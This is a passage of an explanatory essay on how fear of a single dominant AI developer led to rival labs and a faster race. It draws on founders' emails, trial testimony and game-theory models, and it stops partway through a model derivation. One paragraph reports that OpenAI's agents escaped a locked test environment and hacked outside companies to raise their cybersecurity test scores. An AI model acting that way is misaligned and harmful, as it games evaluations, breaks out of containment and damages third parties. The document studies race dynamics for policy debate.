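# How fear of one dominant AI developer creates more rivals and a faster race

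## How the pattern works

The founders of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence say they started them because they feared that a single developer would reach very powerful AI first and be the only one to control it. Each new company then joined the competition that had worried its founders. Economists, AI researchers and the founders disagree about whether this has made the arrival of powerful AI safer or more dangerous.

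A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. California's law on such developers, SB 53, sets a threshold based on computing power instead. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law covers any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Capability is a better test of which developers are at the frontier, because the law's threshold stays fixed as models improve.

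By that test, three companies lead in December 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Their order changes within weeks. On October 27, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of model capability, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 18, OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of Google again, and a newer Google model was third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

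Elon Musk's xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers follow, sometimes closely. On one test of office work, xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Gemini 4 Carbon in the week Gemini topped the overall index. So for now, no company has the sole control that the founders feared. They worried about what would happen if one of these leads became permanent.

The foundings that matter here:

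- DeepMind, 2010 (now part of Google)
- OpenAI, 2015
- Anthropic, 2021
- xAI, 2023
- Safe Superintelligence, 2024
- Thinking Machines Lab, 2025

### The loop

1. One developer pulls ahead, or looks as if it soon will.
2. Other people with money or expertise begin to fear what that developer would do with sole control.
3. One of them founds or backs a *counterweight*, a new developer whose purpose is to keep the leader from being the only holder of the technology.
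4. The leader now has someone who might overtake it, and speeds up.
5. The newcomer, if it does well, becomes powerful in its own right and alarms somebody else.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Testimony such as the emails between OpenAI's founders supports the second and third, though people who start companies also want money and standing, and it is easy to claim a noble motive. The fourth is a prediction about behavior, and a leader already moving as fast as its chips and staff allowed could not speed up much.

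The fifth step could be seen in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal to slow the whole industry down. The critic Dave Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race at that moment and that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build something more careful, and five years later Karpf saw their company as the one that needed watching. His complaint leads toward outside regulation, and he did not propose another AI company. The loop can stop at this step, because it repeats only if the alarmed person has the means to build a rival and thinks a rival is the remedy.

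### Why this is not ordinary competition

If a carmaker sells a dangerous car, its customers suffer and its rivals gain sales. A new carmaker usually means lower prices and better cars for everyone. Two features of frontier AI make competition work differently.

One reason AI developers race is the size of the prize for arriving first. A *race* here means competition in which that prize is so large that developers trade safety for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds an economic model on this trade. In the model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm has limited resources, so what it spends on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making the system safe.

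The other is that one developer can cause a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that harms all developers, including those that stayed out of the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an extreme case in which a disaster permanently reduces every firm's profits to zero, even those of a firm that had already stopped developing. A company that speeds up therefore keeps the whole improvement in its own odds of winning but counts only part of the added danger as its own loss. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), that part is one third when there are three equal companies. The companies do not count harm to the public at all.

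A shared catastrophe also changes a new developer's decision about whether to join the race. Normally a firm can avoid a ruinous market by staying out of it. But Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the AGI model, told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. A person can therefore consistently believe that the race is a terrible idea and still start a company to join it.

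### Two dangers that pull apart

*Concentration of power* means that one person, company or government controls AI strong enough to override everyone else. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its owner wants. Amodei counts AI companies, including his own, as a source of this danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him pointing out that they control large datacenters and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports his unease at how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated in the industry.

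The second danger is an accident caused by haste. A developer trains or releases a system it cannot control because, to keep its lead, it skipped the checks that would have revealed the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts a small example of lost control. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Haste may not have caused that incident, but developers in a hurry may catch fewer such problems while they are still small.

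Reducing the risk of tyranny may raise the risk of an accident, and vice versa. A second developer makes sole control less likely but gives both companies a reason to hurry. Merging the two removes that reason but leaves one organization in sole control. People who think tyranny is the more likely disaster will tend to favor more developers, while those who expect an accident will want fewer. Much of the disagreement about counterweights comes from different judgments about which disaster is more likely, and no model of the race can settle that question.

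### An example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are both trying to build the first very powerful AI, and each must choose to be careful or hasty. A careful company never causes a disaster. A hasty company always beats a careful one, but its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both companies. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first. These figures are illustrative.

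The scoring follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of such races. A company scores 1 if it succeeds first and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival succeeds first, the company scores 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how bad it thinks that outcome would be. A company with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

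| Choices | Chance of disaster | Average score at enmity 1 | Average score at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0% | 0.5 each | 0.9 each |
| One hasty, one careful | 20% | hasty 0.8, careful 0 | hasty 0.8, careful 0.64 |
| Both hasty | 20% | 0.4 each | 0.72 each |

At enmity 1, A does better by rushing whether B is careful (0.8 against 0.5) or rushes (0.4 against 0). The same holds for B, so both rush and score 0.4, although both would have scored 0.5 by taking care. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and Armstrong and colleagues describe how developers might gradually reach one, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' last cut. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applies the name to the AI companies,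 none of which can risk slowing down alone.

At enmity 0.2, a company with a careful rival gets 0.9 from being careful and 0.8 from rushing, so "both careful" becomes an equilibrium too. "Both hasty" remains one, because a company whose rival rushes still does better by rushing as well. Each company will be careful if it trusts the other to be careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

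If the real companies are playing a stag hunt, an agreement to slow down needs assurance more than punishment. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they are. In its version of the game, if losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of that loss is enough to make a mutual halt stable. Executives' statements offer some support for this view. In January 2026, in an exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers were given on a conference stage, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it were ahead.

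Companies also have less reason to be careful when a disaster would hit them all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a similar two-company game in which an unsafe company risks only its own winnings. If each company must pick one policy for the whole race, "both unsafe" is the only equilibrium while the chance of losing those winnings is below about 52 percent, and "both safe" is the only one above about 92 percent. When the disaster is shared, that upper threshold disappears. Even if the chance of disaster in the table rises from 20 to 95 percent, a company facing a hasty rival still does slightly better by rushing, because its own care would not protect it from a disaster its rival causes.

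Now suppose that B can choose whether to enter, and that A would be careful if it had no rival. At enmity 1, B scores 0 if it stays out and 0.4 if it enters and both companies rush. It therefore enters, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent. At enmity 0.2, B scores 0.8 by staying out, and does better by entering only if it expects both companies to be careful. High enmity therefore brings in the second company and makes both companies rush. Fear of what a leader would do with sole control amounts to enmity, so a founder's sincerity does not protect against the resulting race.

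The example assumes that a developer with no rivals would be careful and that only one developer can win. A defender of counterweights would dispute both assumptions, since a lone developer might be careless anyway and several developers might share power. With a single winner, B's entry does not spread power. It replaces certain control by A with a 40 percent chance of control by A, a 40 percent chance of control by B and a 20 percent chance of disaster. A counterweight reduces concentration only if several developers can hold powerful AI at the same time and none can override the others. If the first developer to build it gains control over the rest, a founder can claim at most that their company would be a better winner than the current leader.

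### Five positions

People willing to start a rival developer think control by a single developer is the worse danger, so a second one is worth having even if it speeds up the race somewhat. Opponents don't want more rivals because each new one gives the others another reason to cut back on safety, and nobody can opt out of the result.

One argument for entering the race is that a *careful newcomer* would intend to spend more on safety than the developers already in it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic this way, as an attempt to make companies compete on safety in a "race to the top."

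*Consolidation* would reduce the number of developers by merger, joint project or exclusion, and Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to do this was to encourage groups to merge. Supporters of the remaining position accept that there will be several developers and want a *common pace*, a limit on the speed of capability development that binds all of them at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, moved toward this position in November 2026. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a set milestone.

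## The case for founding a rival

The people who set out to build a counterweight to Google argued from three premises:

- Nobody can stop the development of powerful AI.
- The worst outcome is that one person or company controls it.
- The check within reach is a second developer.

If these claims are true, refusing to build a rival out of caution only leaves the technology to the developer already in front, without preventing it. Much of the reasoning of OpenAI's founders is public because Musk sued the company in 2024, and their old emails came out in court filings and in OpenAI's replies.

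### A counterweight to Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, made most of the argument in an email to Musk on May 25, 2015. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf and startup-like pay for the researchers, and said the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation."

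Altman offered no argument that AI was unstoppable. The best support for founding a rival comes from what Musk had already tried, which Isaacson (2023) describes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. When he heard in late 2013 that Google meant to buy the company, he and a friend tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. He told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google bought DeepMind anyway. In a one-on-one meeting in May 2015, Musk urged President Obama to regulate AI, and came away thinking that Obama understood the danger but would not act.

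Page had also agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and Musk decided the council was a sham. Hassabis had a different grievance. Sebastian Mallaby writes in his history of DeepMind that Musk and Hoffman listened to the company's plans as invited guests and then used them to double-cross Hassabis, who had hoped to gather the best researchers in a single team.

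By the time OpenAI launched, Musk could say that he had tried investing in DeepMind, sitting on its safety council and appealing to the president, and that all three had failed. That makes founding a rival look less like a first resort. But the council had met only once, which is too short a trial to show much about oversight, particularly when one of its members was about to become a competitor.

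Musk gave a simpler explanation in court on April 28, 2026: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word meant someone who favors humans over digital life-forms. Musk said Page had predicted an AI utopia and did not seem to take the risks seriously. He dated the conversation to 2015, but Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. If Isaacson is right, the insult came before Google bought DeepMind and cannot by itself explain why Musk helped start OpenAI two years later.

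Musk's description of Google's position is a better argument for founding a rival than the insult is. Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time, he told the jury, and "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026)). The Daily Upside reported earlier remarks in which he called this a "unipolar world." Someone could accept that description and worry about it even if Page had been very cautious.

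Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in June 2015. The project would "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which he called the distributed version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the plan was meant to keep one company from controlling AI, five people would decide what was good for the world when that was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

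OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015. Musk and Altman had each drafted an opening for the announcement, and both drafts warned against concentrating AI in too few hands. Musk also wanted OpenAI to look like a serious competitor. He told the others to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, saying $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

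On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer the next day. OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had already helped recruit Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, from Google, which ended Musk's friendship with Page. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said he told Page that there would have been no need for "some countervailing force" if Page had been less cavalier about safety.

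### Balancing the leader or beating it

The founders had two ideas of how a rival would help. One was that many AI systems could check one another. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman came to this conclusion over dinner, when they discussed whether a few systems under big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the same reasoning in a draft answer for *Wired* in March 2016. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

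The other idea was to win, and Altman's first email is about someone other than Google reaching advanced AI first. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed, which included "an overwhelming hardware advantage." He thought exclusive access to one company's chip design could put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. A company with an overwhelming advantage is no longer a counterweight to the leader, because it has become the leader.

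OpenAI's founders promised to win the race to AGI and then share the benefits. Everyone else would have to trust them to keep that promise, but the founders did not extend the same trust to DeepMind when it was the likely winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Kokotajlo says the founders did not trust Hassabis with that much power.

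The argument from balance is easier to defend, but anyone who makes it needs some estimate of how much a rival would reduce the risk of dictatorship and how much it would raise the risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a founder thinks a lone leader has a 30 percent chance of becoming a dictator, and that a rival would cut this to 10 percent. If dictatorship and disaster are equally bad, the rival is worth founding as long as it raises the chance of disaster by less than 20 percentage points.

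The founders wrote far more in their emails about the danger of DeepMind winning than about how it would react to a competitor. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Brockman acknowledged the danger of a race most clearly, writing to Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race, but did not say how it would know that it was in one.

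### The fear turns on Musk

In a February 2016 exchange about how much to pay researchers, Musk wrote to Brockman, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Two months later he told an aide that the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control the power of AI.

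"AGI dictatorship" comes from a letter that Sutskever and Brockman wrote in September 2017, and they aimed the phrase at Musk as much as at Hassabis. By then the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars in computing, more than a nonprofit could raise, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and to be chief executive, in an account it published that December while he was suing it. Messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, describe Musk as fairly immovable on owning 50 to 60 percent.

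Musk's own proposal was less absolute than that summary suggests. He wrote to Sutskever on September 13 that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16 he would appoint four, giving him the 25 percent influence he called his minimum comfort level. The plan therefore depended on Musk letting his control shrink on schedule.

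Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI." He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had shown them that control mattered a great deal to him. Musk had also argued that their freedom to quit was their greatest power over him. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so he might keep control whatever his intentions at the time. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship, so it made no sense to them to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

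In the same letter, they told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of money had made them slow to raise the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would give OpenAI no more money until they committed to stay.

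This letter makes a stronger case against sole control than anything Musk wrote, because its argument holds even if the person in charge means well. Altman made the same argument in court in May 2026. "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," he said, however good that person's intentions (Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026)). But the argument applies to the founder of a rival as much as to Hassabis or Musk. A rival founded as a counterweight only adds another potential dictator unless it has some check on its own leader.

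In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman saw Altman as a check on power and thanked him for being a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. Six years later Sutskever wrote a memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying," and helped the board dismiss him. Altman soon returned to his job, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

After the negotiations failed, Musk decided that OpenAI could not compete without a much richer backer. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher then working for Musk at Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow." OpenAI's March 2024 post quotes this phrase without naming Karpathy, so readers can easily mistake it for Musk's. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email on February 1, 2018, and called it exactly right. He wrote that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even its chance of being a counterweight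 was small, though not zero.

OpenAI's team did not want to join Tesla, and Musk left that month. According to OpenAI, he said Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%." He was badly wrong, which helps the case for founding rivals. A nonprofit with a fraction of Google's money grew into a company whose models now alternate with Google's in first place, though it needed billions from Microsoft to get there.

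### A third competitor

In March 2023 Musk signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. He launched xAI that July, before the six months were up. He said the new company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

Musk's public reasons were similar to those he gave in 2015, but now Microsoft was part of the threat. He worried that Microsoft might have more control over OpenAI than OpenAI's own leaders realized (Pastis, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, 2023). If so, the company he had funded as a counterweight was now under another giant's control. In May he said there should be "a significant third horse in the race," next to the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership and Google DeepMind (Axios, *Elon Musk teases new AI project*, 2023). According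 to The Tribune, xAI would build a "good AGI" as an alternative to theirs. Kyle Kosic, who had moved from OpenAI to xAI, made a similar argument in the launch discussion that McBride and Metz covered, calling "monopolization by a couple of entities" the biggest danger of AI.

Isaacson, who talked with Musk that spring, heard other motives. Musk said he needed to focus on making AI safe and could not "just sit around and do nothing." He also feared that Microsoft and Google would give their chatbots a political slant, and he resented having founded and funded OpenAI only to end up outside it.

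The 2015 argument does not fully apply to 2023. Google had no counterbalance in 2015, but by the time of xAI it had a strong one in OpenAI. Justifying a third developer requires a further claim, such as that the existing two might collude or that neither takes safety seriously enough. Musk did make claims of this sort. Still, the number of developers considered too few had risen from one to two, and the argument includes no number at which founders should stop.

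### Publishing models as a counterweight

A developer can also spread power by releasing *open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters are public so that others can run and modify them. A release gives many people the model at once, and it is hard to reverse because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's founders "wanted to have something like a Linux version of AI," Musk told Isaacson, referring to the free operating system that anyone may copy and change. To him, this followed from the argument for balance, because many systems could check one another only if many people were able to build them.

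On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name the court filings black out sent Musk an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?* Sutskever summarized its objection for the other founders: if AI improves very suddenly at some point, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publication would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware build the unsafe one.

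Sutskever did not dispute this. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk answered "Yup." So they had agreed very early that openness was temporary. In 2026, however, Musk's lawyer told the jury that OpenAI had broken its commitments partly by ceasing to be open source.

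Karpathy raised a different problem in 2018. He wrote that an organization that published its research but could not compete with Google might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. He was writing about research papers. Finished models are more useful to people without much money, because the publisher has already paid for the training, but running them still takes hardware. A government or company with large data centers can run far more copies than a university can, so even if both have access to the model, the one with more hardware gains more power from it.

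Some newer companies say they exist to counter the concentration of AI development. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models at the frontier. It argued that otherwise a handful of closed laboratories would control the money, computing power and talent, and lock everyone else out. When Thinking Machines Lab launched in February 2025, it complained more narrowly that knowledge of how to train the best systems was concentrated in the top laboratories, and it planned to publish more of its research and code in response. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, stressed freedom from commercial pressure instead.

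Meta was for some years the largest American company to argue for openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Sutskever had expressed the same reservation in 2016. If developers stop publishing when their models become dangerous, open models will be a weak check on concentrated power at the level of capability the founders feared.

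### Whether the fear was a cover for ambition

A skeptic can read the whole record as a contest among ambitious men who each gave a noble reason for wanting to be in charge. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, made a similar argument about Musk. He told the jury that Musk had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit OpenAI and merge it with Tesla, and that his ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google.

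Witnesses supported part of this. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me." Altman said that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions. He also described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

Musk's later choices do not help him either. He told the jury that profit-seekers must have no hand in AI, to keep it from "killing us all." He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, but avoided elaborating because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was preparing to go public (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Savitt asked him why he had not founded another nonprofit in the eight years after he left OpenAI. Musk answered that he believed OpenAI had been his nonprofit,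 "but they stole it" (Associated Press, 2026).

The verdict does not settle who was sincere, because the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The evidence about sincerity is testimony from people with a great deal to gain or lose, and their own emails. The emails deserve more weight because they predate the lawsuit, and they do show Musk asking for control.

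They don't show that Musk's fear was fake. He was warning people about AI before OpenAI existed, and he gave tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit in which he held no shares. Isaacson reports that even Altman, after months of public attacks from Musk, said in 2023 that Musk "does really care" about how AI turns out. I wouldn't expect Musk's fear and ambition to be neatly separated, because someone who believes that whoever controls AGI will control the world, and who trusts nobody else with it, will want control out of fear.

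Defenders of the founders can also reply that the argument could be right even if the founders' motives were mixed. What Musk wanted in 2017 does not affect whether anyone can stop AI or whether sole control would be the worst outcome. His behavior even supports the fear of sole control. If a man who had spent years warning about one person ruling through AI went on to ask for majority ownership, then warnings and good intentions do little to prevent one person from seeking control.

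A second developer's value as a check depends partly on motives, and how much they matter depends on the kind of check the founder has in mind. A balance of power can work even among selfish people. James Madison defended the separation of powers in the US Constitution on this ground, arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A greedy rival can still stop a leader from dominating everyone, as long as several developers hold comparable power at the same time.

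A founder who hopes to win first and share afterward has no such defense, because that plan depends entirely on the winner's character and on whoever can overrule the winner. Musk's motives for starting xAI matter little as long as it remains one strong developer among several, but if it ever pulls far enough ahead to override the others, the objection that Sutskever and Brockman raised with him in 2017 will fully apply to it.

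## The case against adding rivals

Opponents of a new rival can accept that its founders are sincere and that control by a single developer would be terrible, but still object to adding a rival as the remedy. A rival gives the first developer a reason to hurry, and if that leads to an AI that nobody controls, it no longer matters who would have used it to rule. The rival is also one more company that would have to consent to any later agreement to slow down.

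### The reaction to OpenAI's launch

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) appeared on his blog six days after OpenAI's launch and opens with a parable. In 1920, a group of worried elites foresees that the first nation with an atomic bomb could rule the world. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car and send instructions to every household, but a small mistake in building it destroys half the planet. No country gets a monopoly, but the whole planet is destroyed within a week.

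Alexander pictured AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test a system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are evenly matched. The hope had been that the smartest researchers would all see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. Hassabis's wish to gather the best researchers in one team was a version of this hope. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the system on.

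The argument depends on a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability, and on such an AI being hard to control. Alexander accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, many developers would have roughly equal systems and OpenAI's plan would make sense. Progress since then has been gradual enough for three companies to trade the lead within weeks, which favors the founders' view on the speed of takeoff. It is weaker evidence that AI will be easy to control, because a system can be easy to control until it becomes much more capable.

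He also disputed the premise that sole control is the worst outcome. He argued that governments break up or regulate companies that become powerful enough to rival them. A company could escape this only if its AI could defeat the US military before the government responded, which would require the same sudden progress that makes spreading AI so dangerous. He would prefer constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, but he did not consider Page's rule comparable to extinction. His argument does not address a company that gains power gradually while the government comes to depend on it. Musk's failed appeal to President Obama that year is another reason to doubt that governments would step in.

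Hassabis sent Musk this essay in January 2016, according to the copy of his email from the 2026 trial in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). Earlier filings had blacked out his name. He told Musk that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but his objection was to open publication, and Sutskever conceded much of the point by answering privately that OpenAI would become less open over time.

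*Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve* (2015) described a worry about killer AI that began only once OpenAI existed, and asked whether anyone would publish nuclear designs in the hope that good people would build more bombs than bad ones. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large computing resources, and that the public should oppose secret, large-scale projects. The cost of training has proved Hibbard right about the computing, so a Dr. Amoral with no money is less of a threat than Alexander feared, though one with a large data center is still as much of a threat.

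Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people who worked on AI safety disagreed among themselves, and that many were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI. In a 2017 paper on openness, the philosopher Nick Bostrom partly agreed with the founders, writing that tighter competition makes it less likely that one developer can monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. But a leader with competitors close behind has less time to stop and test.

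Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) applied that point to the company's existence, whether or not it published anything. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to take its time if it thought it was about to do something dangerous, until OpenAI arrived as a credible competitor. Hoffman wrote that this made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it had been before. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Each trusts itself more than the other, so a company that sees its rival skipping steps may launch an AI it considers probably safe before its rival launches one it considers probably unsafe.

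Readers challenged Hoffman's facts in the comments. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed, so there had never been a lone leader to protect. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, thought DeepMind had done far more to start a race when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1, which Asian governments noticed. These replies weaken the claim that OpenAI started the race, but they don't affect the claim that adding a strong competitor makes the others hurry.

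### What the launch did to cooperation

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that on the day OpenAI launched, Yudkowsky "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive." In remarks collected by Quotewise, Yudkowsky says OpenAI's founders thought the problem was secret elites getting hold of AI, when the problem was that nobody knew how to build it.

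About six years after OpenAI's launch, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that it had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation." Members of the forum LessWrong discussed the claim in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One of them argued that there were now two world-leading laboratories instead of one, which made coordination much harder. The same person did not think OpenAI was the worse of the two, and thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

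The weak part of this argument is its claim that OpenAI destroyed cooperation. One skeptic in the discussion doubted that the cooperation would have lasted anyway, and the public record contains little of it beyond a safety council that met once. Even the person who blamed OpenAI for the second laboratory thought others would plausibly have appeared before the critical period. On that view, OpenAI brought the race forward by some years, which still matters if safety research needed those years.

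Yudkowsky now applies the objection to every developer. He called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, then added, "None of this makes a difference" (Windows Central, *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in September 2026 that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

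Yascha Mounk asked the historian Sebastian Mallaby whether this sequence of safety-minded companies means that the technology's natural tendency will decide our fate. Mallaby found that too fatalistic. Opponents of new rivals don't need to claim it either, because if nothing founders did made any difference, there would be no reason to ask them to hold back.

### Why an extra team makes the others less careful

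Armstrong and colleagues had given this worry a mathematical form in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. Their model has five quantities:

- *n*, the number of teams
- *c*, a team's capability, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ
- *s*, the safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total)
- *e*, enmity, from 0 to 1, which is the same between all teams
- μ, the importance of capability compared with risk-taking

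The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Scoring works as in the two-company example, so a team scores 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's result in the race, and μ is the gap in points between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 1, that point equals the whole gap, so a weak team that takes no precautions can beat a strong team that takes all of them. If μ is 4, the point makes up only a quarter of the gap.

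Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ.
2. Finishing first instead of letting a rival do so is worth *se* to it, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team then scores 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
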